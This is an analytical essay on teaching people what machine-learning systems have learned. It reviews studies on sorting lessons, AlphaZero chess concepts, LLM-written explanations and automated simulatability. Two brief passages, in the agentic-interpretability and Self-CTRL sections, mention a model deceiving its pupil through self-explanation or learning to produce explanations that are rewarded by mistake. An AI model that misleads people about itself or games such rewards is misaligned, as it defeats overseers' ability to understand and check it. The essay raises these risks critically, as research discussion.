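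### Why learning a part first should help

As in the Island Game, Ai and colleagues assume that people search through possible programs, and each additional clause multiplies the possibilities. Someone who can already merge treats merging as a single action, so they have fewer clauses left to find. They also have more actions to choose from, but this enlarges the search less than having fewer clauses shrinks it. In the researchers' simplified count, someone who can merge chooses among eight predicates for each of three clauses, which gives 8³ = 512 possibilities. Someone who can't merge chooses among six predicates for each of five clauses, which gives 6⁵ = 7,776.

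This count leaves out the work of learning to merge. Together the two rules have six clauses, one more than the single program. Learning in parts can still be easier because the total number of possibilities is the sum of those in two short searches, rather than their product, as in one long search.

### Fruits on a balance

The experiment replaced the numbers with pictures of fruits whose weights people could not see. To compare two fruits, people put them on an on-screen balance, which tilted towards the heavier one. They therefore had to work out the order by weighing and could not rely on what they knew about numbers.

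In the merging lesson, participants saw two rows of fruits, each sorted by weight, and chose which of two combined rows was correct. Everyone learned whether their choice was right. Half also saw pictures and text, based on Metagol's merging rule, that walked through a correct and an incorrect series of steps. The text might explain that fruit C goes before fruit B because C is lighter. The other half saw empty boxes in their place.

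In the sorting lesson, people arranged six to ten fruits by weight. They saw how many comparisons a robot had used for the same fruits and were encouraged to use fewer. Nobody received an explanation of sorting, because an explanation would have revealed merging too early to those who learned to sort first.

The researchers separately varied the order of the lessons and the explanations of merging, which made four groups. They recruited 124 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed the 79 whose scores on a test of abstract pattern puzzles were within one standard deviation of the average. These participants had no background in programming. All four groups took the sorting test last.

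### A score for partly sorted fruit

Few people sort ten fruits perfectly, so the researchers gave credit for answers that were nearly right. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares each fruit's position in the answer with its correct position. If *d* is the difference between the two and *n* is the number of fruits, the score is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Suppose someone gives the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5, where 1 is the lightest fruit and 6 is the heaviest. Fruit 6 is three places too early, and fruits 3, 4 and 5 are each one place too late, so the sum of *d*² is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. The score is 1 − 72/210, or about 0.66. If ρ was negative, the researchers removed the minus sign and halved the result, because the person might have sorted well but in the wrong direction. A completely reversed order has a ρ of −1, so it scores 0.5.

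The score does not depend on the number of weighings. Someone who compares every pair of fruits can score as well as someone who uses merge sort, although merge sort's main advantage is that it needs fewer comparisons.

### Better scores after learning to merge first

People who learned merging first scored significantly higher on the sorting test (F = 10.4, p = .001). Explanations made no significant difference to merging scores or sorting scores. There was also no interaction, meaning no sign that explanations helped more with one order than with the other. We can work out approximate sorting scores for the four groups from the averages that Ai and colleagues give for separate sorting strategies:

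| | With explanations of merging | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Merging first | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Sorting first | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The best-scoring group learned merging first and saw no explanations. Its lead over the group that did see them could be chance, but nothing in the scores suggests that a larger experiment would have shown a benefit from explanations.

The researchers had predicted that explanations would not improve merging, because Metagol's rule takes no less work than the basic solution and so falls outside the cognitive window. The window also limits the number of clauses in a rule, which the researchers had earlier estimated at two for online participants. The merging rule has three, so explanations should have made people worse at merging, but they had no significant effect.

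Forgetting may also explain the advantage of learning merging first, and more simply than a smaller search does. People in the merging-first groups took the sorting test right after practising sorting. The others learned to merge in between, so they had more time to forget what they had practised. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to remember best what comes first or last in a series, but argue that the changes in people's strategies reflect more than differences in recall. A better control would have given the merging-first groups an unrelated task, as long as the merging training, just before the test.

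The search argument also concerns how easily people find merge sort, but only 2.5% and 10% of the test answers in the two merging-first groups resembled it. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something else. Merging may have been an easier introduction to the balance, and so helped people learn more from the sorting practice that followed.

### How people's strategies changed

The researchers recorded every weighing and compared each person's sequence with those of 24 sorting programs. They counted a match if the person and the program compared many of the same pairs in a similar order. Between a quarter and a half of the practice answers, and slightly fewer of the test answers, matched no program.

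The table shows the strategy whose share of answers grew most in each group:

| Group | Strategy | Share in practice | Share in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging first, with explanations | quick sort | 17.5% | 23.8% |
| Merging first, without explanations | merge sort | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| Sorting first, with explanations | dictionary sort | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Sorting first, without explanations | insertion sort | 18.4% | 24.3% |

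In quick sort, people choose one fruit, divide the rest into a lighter and a heavier pile, and do the same within each pile. In insertion sort, they put each new fruit in its place among those already in order. Dictionary sort is similar, but people find the place faster by starting in the middle.

These changes are small. A group of 20 people gave 160 answers in the test, so the growth in quick sort amounts to about 10 answers and the growth in merge sort to about 12. The number of people who used quick sort at least once rose from 7 to 13, and the number who used merge sort rose from 2 to 9. Both increases were statistically significant, but the test had eight questions and the practice had only four, so both numbers would probably have risen even if nobody's habits had changed.

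Ai and colleagues suggest that the explanations taught people to avoid unnecessary comparisons by dividing a problem into parts, as quick sort and dictionary sort do. But the two groups that learned sorting first had practised it before anyone taught them merging, and 22.5% of the practice answers in one group and 15.8% in the other already resembled quick sort. In the group that supposedly adopted quick sort, the share was 23.8%, barely higher than the 22.5% seen in practice.

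Two other studies show that people often find sorting methods by themselves. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) asked adults to sort six pictures into a hidden order by comparing pairs. Of the 150 who had no one to learn from, 66 used a recognizable algorithm. In *Children spontaneously discover efficient solutions to a difficult sorting task*, Yang, Thompson and Kidd (2025) similarly asked 123 children aged four to nine to sort rabbits hidden behind a wall by height. In 34% of the trials they analysed, the children's comparisons contained the pattern of a known algorithm. If people use known algorithms without being taught, then their using one after a lesson is weak evidence that the lesson worked.

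Answers that resembled quick sort scored higher than the group's other answers, 0.83 against 0.73 (p = .043). Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, this p-value comes from a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. People also chose their own strategies, so those who were better at sorting may have been more likely to choose quick sort.

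### Is this ultra-strong machine learning?

In 2025, Muggleton and colleagues listed the sorting study among past work that "achieved" ultra-strong machine learning. But the same paper makes a positive explanatory effect a necessary condition, and the sorting study found no significant effect of explanations on either score, so it did not demonstrate ultra-strong learning by that definition. The effect of lesson order can't substitute for an explanatory effect, because the researchers chose the order, and people who had never seen anything Metagol learned also scored higher when they were taught merging first.

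Muggleton and colleagues also write that the explanations supported people in "rediscovering merge sort". But merge sort became more common mainly in the group that learned merging first without explanations. In the group that learned merging first with explanations, only about four of 160 test answers resembled merge sort. Ai and colleagues were more careful in the slides they presented in 2023, writing that incremental learning and explanations "had a USML potential".

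It was still reasonable to look at strategies, because people may change their method before they become more accurate, and a score that ignores the number of weighings doesn't show whether someone has become faster. But to show that the explanations caused such a change, the researchers would have to compare people who saw them with people who did not, for instance by counting how many weighings each group needed to reach the same accuracy. Instead, they mostly looked for changes within each group and highlighted the strategy that changed most. This can suggest a hypothesis for the next experiment, but it is weak evidence that the hypothesis is true.

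### Separating the model from the lesson

*A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (Zhao, Lucas and Bramley, 2023) gives better evidence that order can matter. People saw "magic eggs" that changed the length of a stick. An egg multiplied the number of segments in the stick by its number of stripes, then removed one segment for each of its spots. Some people first saw three examples with only stripes, then three with both stripes and spots. Others saw the harder three first. By the end, everyone could see all six examples, but 38% of those who started with the easy ones described the right rule, compared with 6% of the others. Most people who started with the hard examples came up with a complicated rule, and about half of these then kept it or made it more complicated.

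The order of examples also influenced which of two equally good rules people chose. In another version, the examples fitted both "multiply, then subtract" and "subtract, then multiply". About 25% of people who saw the multiplication examples first described the "multiply, then subtract" rule, compared with 9% of those who saw the subtraction examples first.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) reports two studies in which a total of 713 people gave feedback on an AI's outputs. The order of the outputs had only small effects on the quality of the feedback. This is compatible with the results about eggs and sticks, because people can judge one output without having understood the previous one. Order probably matters most when a later idea uses an earlier one.

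This complicates Schmid, Muggleton and colleagues' definition of comprehensibility, which depends on a program and a group of readers. The same readers may score differently on the same program after a different first lesson. A low score might mean that the program is hard to understand, or that the teacher started with the wrong part.

The sorting trial didn't measure how comprehensible Metagol's sorting program is, since nobody saw the program or an explanation of it. Researchers could test this by teaching some people the version that uses merging and others the five-clause version, with several lesson orders for each. If people did better with the merging version even when each version was taught in its best order, that would be a reason to call it more comprehensible. If its advantage disappeared when people learned merging last, its division into parts would be useful mainly for deciding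 what to teach first.

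## Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The lessons about chemistry, the Island Game and sorting all began with a learned program that the researchers could read. Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, but what it learned is stored in the weights of a neural network rather than in readable text. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in this network that human players lacked, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters through examples alone.

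AlphaZero never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its internal values. Strong play may also depend on ideas that are less familiar to humans. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain new concepts, or they may represent the old ones in a form that is harder to detect.

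### Finding a concept as a direction

When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues searched two layers, one of which produces 16,384 activations. They represent a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. To score a position for the concept, they multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and a position scores higher the further its activations lie in that direction.

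To find these weights without human labels, the researchers used AlphaZero's search, which explores possible continuations before the program moves. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one from the same search. They assumed that the better plan increases the presence of some concept, so its positions should score higher at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

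Here v is the list of weights, z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the better and worse continuations, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' sizes, ignoring minus signs. Suppose a layer had only three activations:

| | Better continuation | Worse continuation |
|---|---|---|
| After one move | 2, 5, 1 | 3, 1, 1 |
| After two moves | 4, 3, 0 | 1, 2, 6 |

The weights 0, 1, 0 pick out the middle activation. They give the better continuation scores of 5 and 3 and the worse one scores of 1 and 2, so they meet both conditions. The weights 1, 0, 0 fail after one move, because 2 is less than 3. Keeping the sum small pushes most weights to zero, as in a sparse linear model. (A list of zeros would also satisfy the inequality as printed, so a usable version has to require some minimum gap.)

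For plans meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added worse continuations that branch off later in the plan, which leaves fewer directions that fit by accident.

### Checking that another network can learn it

Many of these directions describe something players already know, or apply to only one position. The researchers therefore concentrated on ideas that AlphaZero had learned late. They took two versions of the program and used positions where the two chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale of playing strength, which means it should score about 61% against the weaker one.

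They then tested whether each concept was teachable, with an earlier version of AlphaZero as the pupil:

1. They collected other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred continuation scored higher on the concept than a worse one at every step. They called these positions prototypes.
2. They chose the latest version from AlphaZero's training that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
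3. They trained this pupil to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
4. They measured how often the pupil chose the same move as the final version on the remaining prototypes.

Any pupil might improve by imitating a stronger player, so the researchers also trained pupils on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These pupils improved much less. For some concepts, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes achieved as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. The pupils taught with prototypes also got better at random positions, so they learned more than the intended concept.

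This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. To check whether the rest were new, the researchers tried to reconstruct each one from the main directions in the activations for AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of directions for grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match for every number of directions they used. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones.

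A concept can pass the novelty check even if a grandmaster already knows it, because players don't use everything they know in their games. Passing the teachability check doesn't show that a person could learn the concept, because the pupil has the same architecture as its teacher and learns by adjusting its weights, which a person can't do. Like a count of leaves or conditions, the check is a proxy that involves no readers, but it is more demanding because a model has to learn the concept and use it on new positions. The researchers showed people only concepts that had passed, so we don't know whether people would have found the rejected ones harder.

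### The grandmasters' results

The four grandmasters hold or have held world championship titles. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, 13 in total, with four puzzles per concept in each test. Each puzzle was a position in which the grandmaster had to find the best move, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

In the first phase, the players solved puzzles without help. In the second, they had a fixed amount of time to learn from AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

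| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The article gives the last change as 6 points, which would be correct for 7 of 16.) Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before they saw AlphaZero's moves and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards.

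In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to the square e3, a natural way to bring it into play. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king's position enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without the advance, White would be losing. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

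### Did they learn the concepts?

The improvement is less certain than the article suggests. Players did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which they call statistically significant. But players can only gain or lose whole puzzles, and with a total gain of 11 puzzles spread over the concepts this way, the usual standard error is at least 0.32. The p-value is then about 0.02 at best. A simpler test that only compares the eight rises with the two falls gives a p-value of 0.11, which is not significant. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept and say statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

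Even if the improvement is real, it may have little to do with the 13 concepts. All four players saw AlphaZero's moves, so there was no control group. They might have improved through practice, or learned from the solutions that the obvious move was usually wrong and looked for stranger moves in the second test. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already search for non-obvious ideas routinely. That is a fair point, but the same players had missed three quarters of the puzzles in the first test.

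People can also learn from a strong program without anyone selecting concepts for them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players improved after DeepMind's program AlphaGo introduced its unusual moves. Grandmasters might therefore also have improved if they had spent the same amount of time on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

The researchers had used this comparison for the neural networks, and it would have been just as useful for people. They could have made it without more grandmasters. Each player could have studied two concepts and then solved puzzles on those two and two others. If players had improved only on the concepts they studied, practice and a general taste for strange moves could not have explained the improvement.

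### Teaching without symbolic form

AlphaZero doesn't meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion as he worded it, even though the grandmasters improved, because the criterion also requires a symbolic hypothesis. AlphaZero's concepts are lists of weights, which the players never saw, and the method produces no written description of them. The players learned only from selected examples.

But it is very hard to tell what a player has learned without a description of the concept. Researchers could compare the chemistry students' rules with Metagol's, and the Island Game players' comments with MIPlain's, but they have nothing from AlphaZero to compare with a player's account. In another puzzle for the concept behind the bishop's detour, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans exploit the opponent's weaknesses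 and improve the placement of White's pieces, a description that would fit a great deal of good chess. They admit that what the examples share may not be clear. Their graph of how the concepts relate to ones people have already named links this concept to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but it doesn't show when to use it.

Michie's comparison with studying the data alone is also difficult to apply, because AlphaZero produced its own data by playing. Grandmasters who study a selection of AlphaZero's games for the same length of time would probably be the closest equivalent to a self-learning group. The study therefore does not show that AlphaZero would meet the criterion even without its symbolic requirement, though it does show that researchers can turn part of what a neural network has learned into a lesson and test it on the world's best players.

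### A tutor that answers questions

Schut and colleagues suggested that grandmasters might learn more if they could try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) go further in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They want a language model to teach people about itself in conversation, keeping track of what each person knows and adapting its explanations to match. In their hypothetical example, a version of AlphaZero based on a language model finds out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles just beyond the player's current ability, and answers questions about them.

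Kim and colleagues point to a method that gives an invented name a practical use. It adds a new word to a model's vocabulary for one of the model's own concepts, such as what it treats as a good answer. People can then use the word in conversation with the model. This would supply part of what the AlphaZero study lacked, but the name is useful only if people learn what it refers to.

Kim and colleagues propose testing whether people can predict how the machine's concept applies to new cases. This is a form of simulatability, so it would show that someone had learned the concept but not that the concept was any good. They therefore also want to measure results on practical tasks, such as whether people find a model's faults faster.

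They worry that controlled comparisons will be exceptionally difficult because the person's replies shape the explanation, so no two people receive the same one. This seems too pessimistic. Lessons with a human tutor also differ from pupil to pupil, but researchers can still randomly assign people to a tutor or to private study and give everyone the same test. The results would show whether the tutoring worked, but not which part of it helped.

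A more serious objection is that the model may mislead its pupil. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may not be the right tool for a deceptive model, and that even an honest conversation may miss important behaviour. For high-stakes uses they prefer methods that inspect the network directly. They also suggest combining the two: researchers would alter parts of the network, have the model explain what changed, and check its explanation against the effects. This might expose some false explanations, but the teaching itself doesn't provide the check, because a pupil could pass a test on everything the model explained and still know nothing about what it left out.

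### Should AI scientists have to teach their discoveries?

Unlike a chess concept, a discovery about nature may be something other people need to build on. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns that AI systems could produce theories that predict experiments extremely well but nobody can understand, much as people already use chess engines whose play they can't match. Scientists who understand a theory can find its errors, think of new hypotheses by analogy and recognise where it stops working.

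In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King turns this concern into a test of whether scientists taught by the AI can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they could not before. King includes this test among nine criteria for the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to develop AI capable of Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, and asks for a controlled study of human performance as evidence. The control is essential because the grandmasters' improvement would also pass a test that only compared people before and after teaching. Such a study may be hard to arrange when only a few people know enough to follow the discovery.

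King adds that an explanation must be faithful to the evidence and reasoning behind the discovery, because language models can produce persuasive but unfaithful accounts. Passing a performance test doesn't guarantee this, since a simplified or even false explanation may help people make correct predictions over a limited range. Someone would have to check the explanation separately against the experiment or proof.

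The strongest objection to making this a requirement is that some valuable discoveries may not be teachable. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and its public database covers more than 200 million of them. But it doesn't derive these structures from a compact theory that a biologist could learn. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) calls it an "unlearnable" discovery because it has not yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold. It would make no sense to withhold accurate structures from biologists for this reason. King's own approach partly avoids the problem by reporting correctness, explanation and other qualities separately, so a system could receive full credit for a correct prediction and none for teaching.

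As AI improves, better human performance may also become a weaker reason to teach people what it knows. King cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where the AI was better than people, human involvement often made the results worse. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) gives a reason that would still apply. It assumes that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, and argues that people should still take part in science because it is one of the main ways humanity learns to understand and govern its world. On this view, scientists would have reason to learn what a machine has discovered even if they could never use it as well as the machine does.

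## Language models as writers, judges and readers of explanations

Tests with human readers are slow and expensive, and the test of AlphaZero's concepts required grandmasters. Someone also has to write the explanations. For the Island Game and the sorting lessons, researchers turned learned rules into text by hand and had to start again for each new subject. Language models can write such explanations in seconds. Researchers also use the models to rate explanations and to stand in for human readers in tests.

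In a 2025 trial, Muggleton and colleagues used language models to write and rate explanations, but tested the explanations on people. The models' ratings can therefore be compared with what people learned.

### Halving the suspects

The lesson was about finding a fault in an electrical circuit. Each circuit has exactly one broken gate (a junction that passes current on only if it receives current from all its inputs), so a lightbulb stays dark. To test the circuit, a person supplies power at some point in the middle. If the bulb lights, the fault is before that point. The skill is choosing a test that rules out many gates whatever the result.

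Suppose there are eight gates in a row, all equally likely to be broken. A test after the fourth gate leaves four suspects either way, the next test leaves two, and the third finds the fault. A test after the first gate will probably leave seven suspects. If *p* is the smaller group's share of the suspects, the expected information from a test is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

For the test in the middle, *p* is 4/8 and the result is 1 bit, the most a test with two outcomes can give. For the test after the first gate, *p* is 1/8 and the result is 0.54 bits.

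Circuits with branches are harder. In one example from the paper, gates 1 and 2 both feed gate 3, which feeds gates 4 and 5, and the bulb needs current from both of these:

| Test after gate | Bulb lights if the fault is in | Bulb stays dark if the fault is in | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.72 bits |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.72 bits |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 0.97 bits |
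| 4 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0.72 bits |
| 5 | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.72 bits |

Gates 1, 2 and 3 come before gate 4, but a fault in any of them also cuts off gate 5, so supplying power after gate 4 won't light the bulb. A gate belongs in the first group only if all its current passes through the test point on the way to the bulb.

An ILP system called Hopper learned this strategy in five steps, using a single circuit for each. It first invented a predicate for whether all of a gate's current passes through a given point. It then used this predicate to split the gates into two groups, counted the gates in each group, compared the counts and chose the most balanced test.

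### From programs to prose

Two language models that specialise in code described Hopper's programs in plain English. A third model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, combined their descriptions into one explanation. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini then rated the explanations from 1 to 10. Their instructions listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, and included an expert's explanation for reference.

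The explanations were generally rated higher when the code models had described the programs first, especially when the programs' predicates had meaningless names. The researchers also applied the method to the rules for the Island Game and for merging. The models rated the new explanations above the handmade ones from the earlier trials, which they described as short on context and depth. But the handmade texts, such as "Opponent has no pair", were captions for pictures of a particular board. A model that rates only the captions may mark them down for omitting what the pictures showed.

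An incorrect explanation could still get high ratings. The three models gave 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 to one that told readers to follow a path from the battery to the bulb, count the gates before and after each test point, and choose the point that splits them most evenly. In the five-gate circuit, someone who followed the path through gates 1, 3 and 4 would wrongly think that the tests after gates 1 and 3 were equally good.

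The researchers therefore checked the best-rated quarter by hand before choosing one text for each of three lessons. For the second lesson, on dividing the gates into two groups, they rejected other highly rated texts that did not take the circuit's structure into account. But the text they chose also seems to be wrong. Its rule selects gates that receive all their power from the test point, when it should select gates that send all their current through it. Both rules produce the same two groups for the test after gate 3, but for the test after gate 4 the text's rule puts no gates in the first group.

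The third lesson was about choosing the best test. In 38 words, the expert tells the reader to note the sizes of the two groups for each test, then choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The machine-written text has more than 300 words and introduces a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", because the researchers had asked in their prompt for a new name for each relevant predicate. As with the invented predicates in the family programs, readers had to learn what each name meant, and the text doesn't explain how to divide the circuit.

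### The trial with people

The researchers recruited 150 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and excluded six who took unusually long. Of the remaining 144 people, 40 learned by themselves, 62 received the machine-written explanations and 42 received the expert-written ones. Everyone saw pictures showing the right answers to the practice problems. For the two groups that received explanations, the pictures also had highlights based on the learned programs.

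After the three lessons, everyone chose which test to perform first in each of 15 new problems. Five were about circuits, five about finding a clog in a system of water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. Halving the possibilities is a good strategy in all three, so the last two sets showed whether people could apply what they had learned to other kinds of problems.

The researchers had committed in advance to comparing the three groups in each domain. They found no significant difference for circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). By these tests, neither kind of explanation had a detectable explanatory effect, so the trial did not meet the ultra-strong criterion.

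Two features of the experiment may have hidden a small benefit. First, everyone saw a worked example before the circuit problems showing that a good test leaves few suspects whatever its result, so the self-learning group also received a short explanation of the strategy. Second, poor choices could still score well. Each score was the information from the chosen test, scaled so that the best available test scored 1. If the researchers scaled by simple division, every test except the best one would score 0.74 in the five-gate circuit, so a good lesson could not raise the average much.

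The researchers then ran an unplanned analysis, dividing people by their first-trial score into 56 who began well and 88 who did not. Among those who began well, people with the expert-written text did much better on circuits than the self-learning group (d = 1.08, a difference of about one standard deviation between the averages; p = 0.046). They also did better than people with the machine-written text (d = 0.97, p = 0.038). The machine-written text gave no significant advantage over self-learning (p = 0.75).

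These results suggest a hypothesis for another trial, but they are much weaker evidence than the planned tests. The 56 people were split into three groups, averaging fewer than 19 each. Only very large differences reach significance in groups that small, so the published differences are probably larger than the true ones. For the other two domains, the researchers had to divide people again, by reading time. Expert texts then helped slow readers with lists, but with water pipes they helped quick readers, and only on the harder problems. If the "first trial" was the first of the 15 problems, it came after the lessons, so the explanations may have influenced who counted as having begun well.

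Muggleton and colleagues conclude that there is a systematic gap between the models' ratings and what people learn. They suggest that the machine-written texts were too complex for the task, in line with the cognitive window. This is plausible, but the texts also differed in correctness, since one machine-written text seems to have reversed a key relation. The trial shows that a text can receive high ratings and still give people no measurable help. It doesn't show that the models preferred the text that taught people less, because the researchers report no ratings for the expert-written texts, which the models had used as reference answers.

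The models that wrote these explanations date from early 2025, and current models may write better lessons. But researchers would still need a way to tell which lessons are good.

### What the ratings measure

*XAI-Arena* (2026) argues for using language models as judges. Researchers usually have to choose between human raters and proxy measures, and they lack a method that is repeatable, works on a large scale and still reflects what people need. The paper cites studies of other tasks, such as summarising text, in which models' ratings correlated moderately to strongly with people's.

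People's ratings don't measure learning either. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that longer explanations of recommendations tended to get higher ratings from both people (a correlation of 0.458) and language models (0.506). A model that perfectly imitated human raters would also tend to favour long explanations. For the circuit lessons, the instruction to consider depth and level of detail probably strengthened this tendency.

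Language models may be especially poor at noticing that a text is too long. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people and three language models judged 24 explanations of software failures. The people and models largely agreed on whether an explanation identified the cause and helped the reader act on it. But the models judged about 90% of the explanations brief enough, while the people judged only 58% brief enough.

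The wording of the question also matters. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examined explanations of why a system had refused a request. If a request fails for two reasons, an explanation that gives only one is true, but someone who fixes only that problem will be refused again. The researchers could check exactly whether changing the facts named in an explanation would reverse the decision, and they compared the results with ratings from three language models.

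The researchers measured how often the ratings placed a good explanation above a bad one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. When they asked whether the stated reasons were true, the ratings barely separated faithful explanations from unfaithful ones (0.54 to 0.56). When they asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the ratings from GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and those from Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but those from Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. Asking about consequences can therefore work very well with a strong enough model, but the researchers needed the exact check to find out which models were strong enough.

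For a lesson, the corresponding question would be whether people will do better after reading it. The answer is much harder to check because someone has to teach them.

### Language models in place of readers

Researchers can give a language model the reader's task instead of having it judge an explanation. In automated simulatability, a language model called the simulator reads explanations of another model and predicts that model's output, as people do in forward simulation.

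Researchers use language models in place of human participants mainly because the models cost less. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of explaining text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. It tested 24,560 combinations of classifier, dataset, explanation method and other settings with GPT-4o mini, for about $7. At the rate of pay in the first house-price experiment, $7 would have paid for fewer than three people.

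Another use is in training. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes how a language model can learn to explain itself if its explanations are rewarded for helping a simulator predict its behaviour. This training needs far more judgements than people could provide. Simulator errors also do more harm here, because the model may learn to produce explanations that are rewarded by mistake.

ConSim's explanations consist of concepts, which are directions in a network's activations, as in the AlphaZero study. ConSim describes each concept by the words that activate it most. The simulator first reads a description of the task and may also read a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It then sees some texts with the classifier's answers, sometimes with an explanation of each answer. Finally, it predicts the classifier's answers for new texts without seeing explanations, which could reveal the answers.

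GPT-4o mini and two Gemini models produced similar rankings of the explanation methods. But when the prompt contained the real class names, explanations made no significant difference to GPT-4o mini's predictions. Poché and colleagues suspected that the model was classifying the texts itself without using the explanations. They therefore also replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", and explanations then clearly helped.

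### How simulators bypass explanations

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a 2026 paper with the same first author, tests this suspicion. The researchers used six datasets, including biographies, film reviews and news articles, and four simulators with up to 15 billion parameters. In each run, a simulator predicted a classifier's answers for 20 texts, and the researchers repeated the runs with 50 different selections.

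The researchers compared prompts that contained different amounts of information. The shortest had only the task and the names of the classes. A second prompt added 20 texts with the classifier's answers. Others contained one of three kinds of explanation: concepts, scores for the importance of each word, or reasons written by a language model. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong about half of them, to separate imitating the classifier from solving the original task. A simulator that classified every text correctly would score only 50%.

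Even so, simulators with the shortest prompt scored above 70% on several datasets. This required making the same mistake as the classifier on at least 40% of the texts it got wrong, although the simulators had never seen any of its answers. This can happen if both confuse the same classes, so a high score is not evidence that a simulator has learned anything from an explanation.

For three of the four simulators, concepts generally raised the score by one to three percentage points compared with the same prompt without them. The other kinds of explanation added less or nothing. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations. Predictions from any two of the prompts agreed 77% to 90% of the time on average, so most predictions stayed the same when the prompt changed.

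The clearest failure was with film reviews. Given only the task and the class names, the simulators matched the review's true sentiment more than 90% of the time. But across all the prompts, they matched the classifier's answers only 45% to 53% of the time. The simulators were evidently judging the sentiment themselves. Explicitly instructing them to reproduce the classifier's answers, even when those seemed wrong, did not fix the problem and generally lowered the scores.

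The quality of the explanation also seemed to matter little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described its main concept for dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another described a concept that counted against being a dentist with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". Both methods had an average score of 71.2%.

Hiding the class names, as ConSim did, creates another shortcut. The researchers added a fake method whose only concepts were the class names. For example, it attributes the classifier's choice of Class_0 to the concept "surgeon", which reveals what Class_0 means but nothing about how the classifier works. With hidden names, this method beat every real one and scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation. With visible names, it scored only 0.2 points higher than no explanation. Some of the benefit that ConSim found with hidden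 names may therefore have come from explanations that helped the simulator work out what the labels meant.

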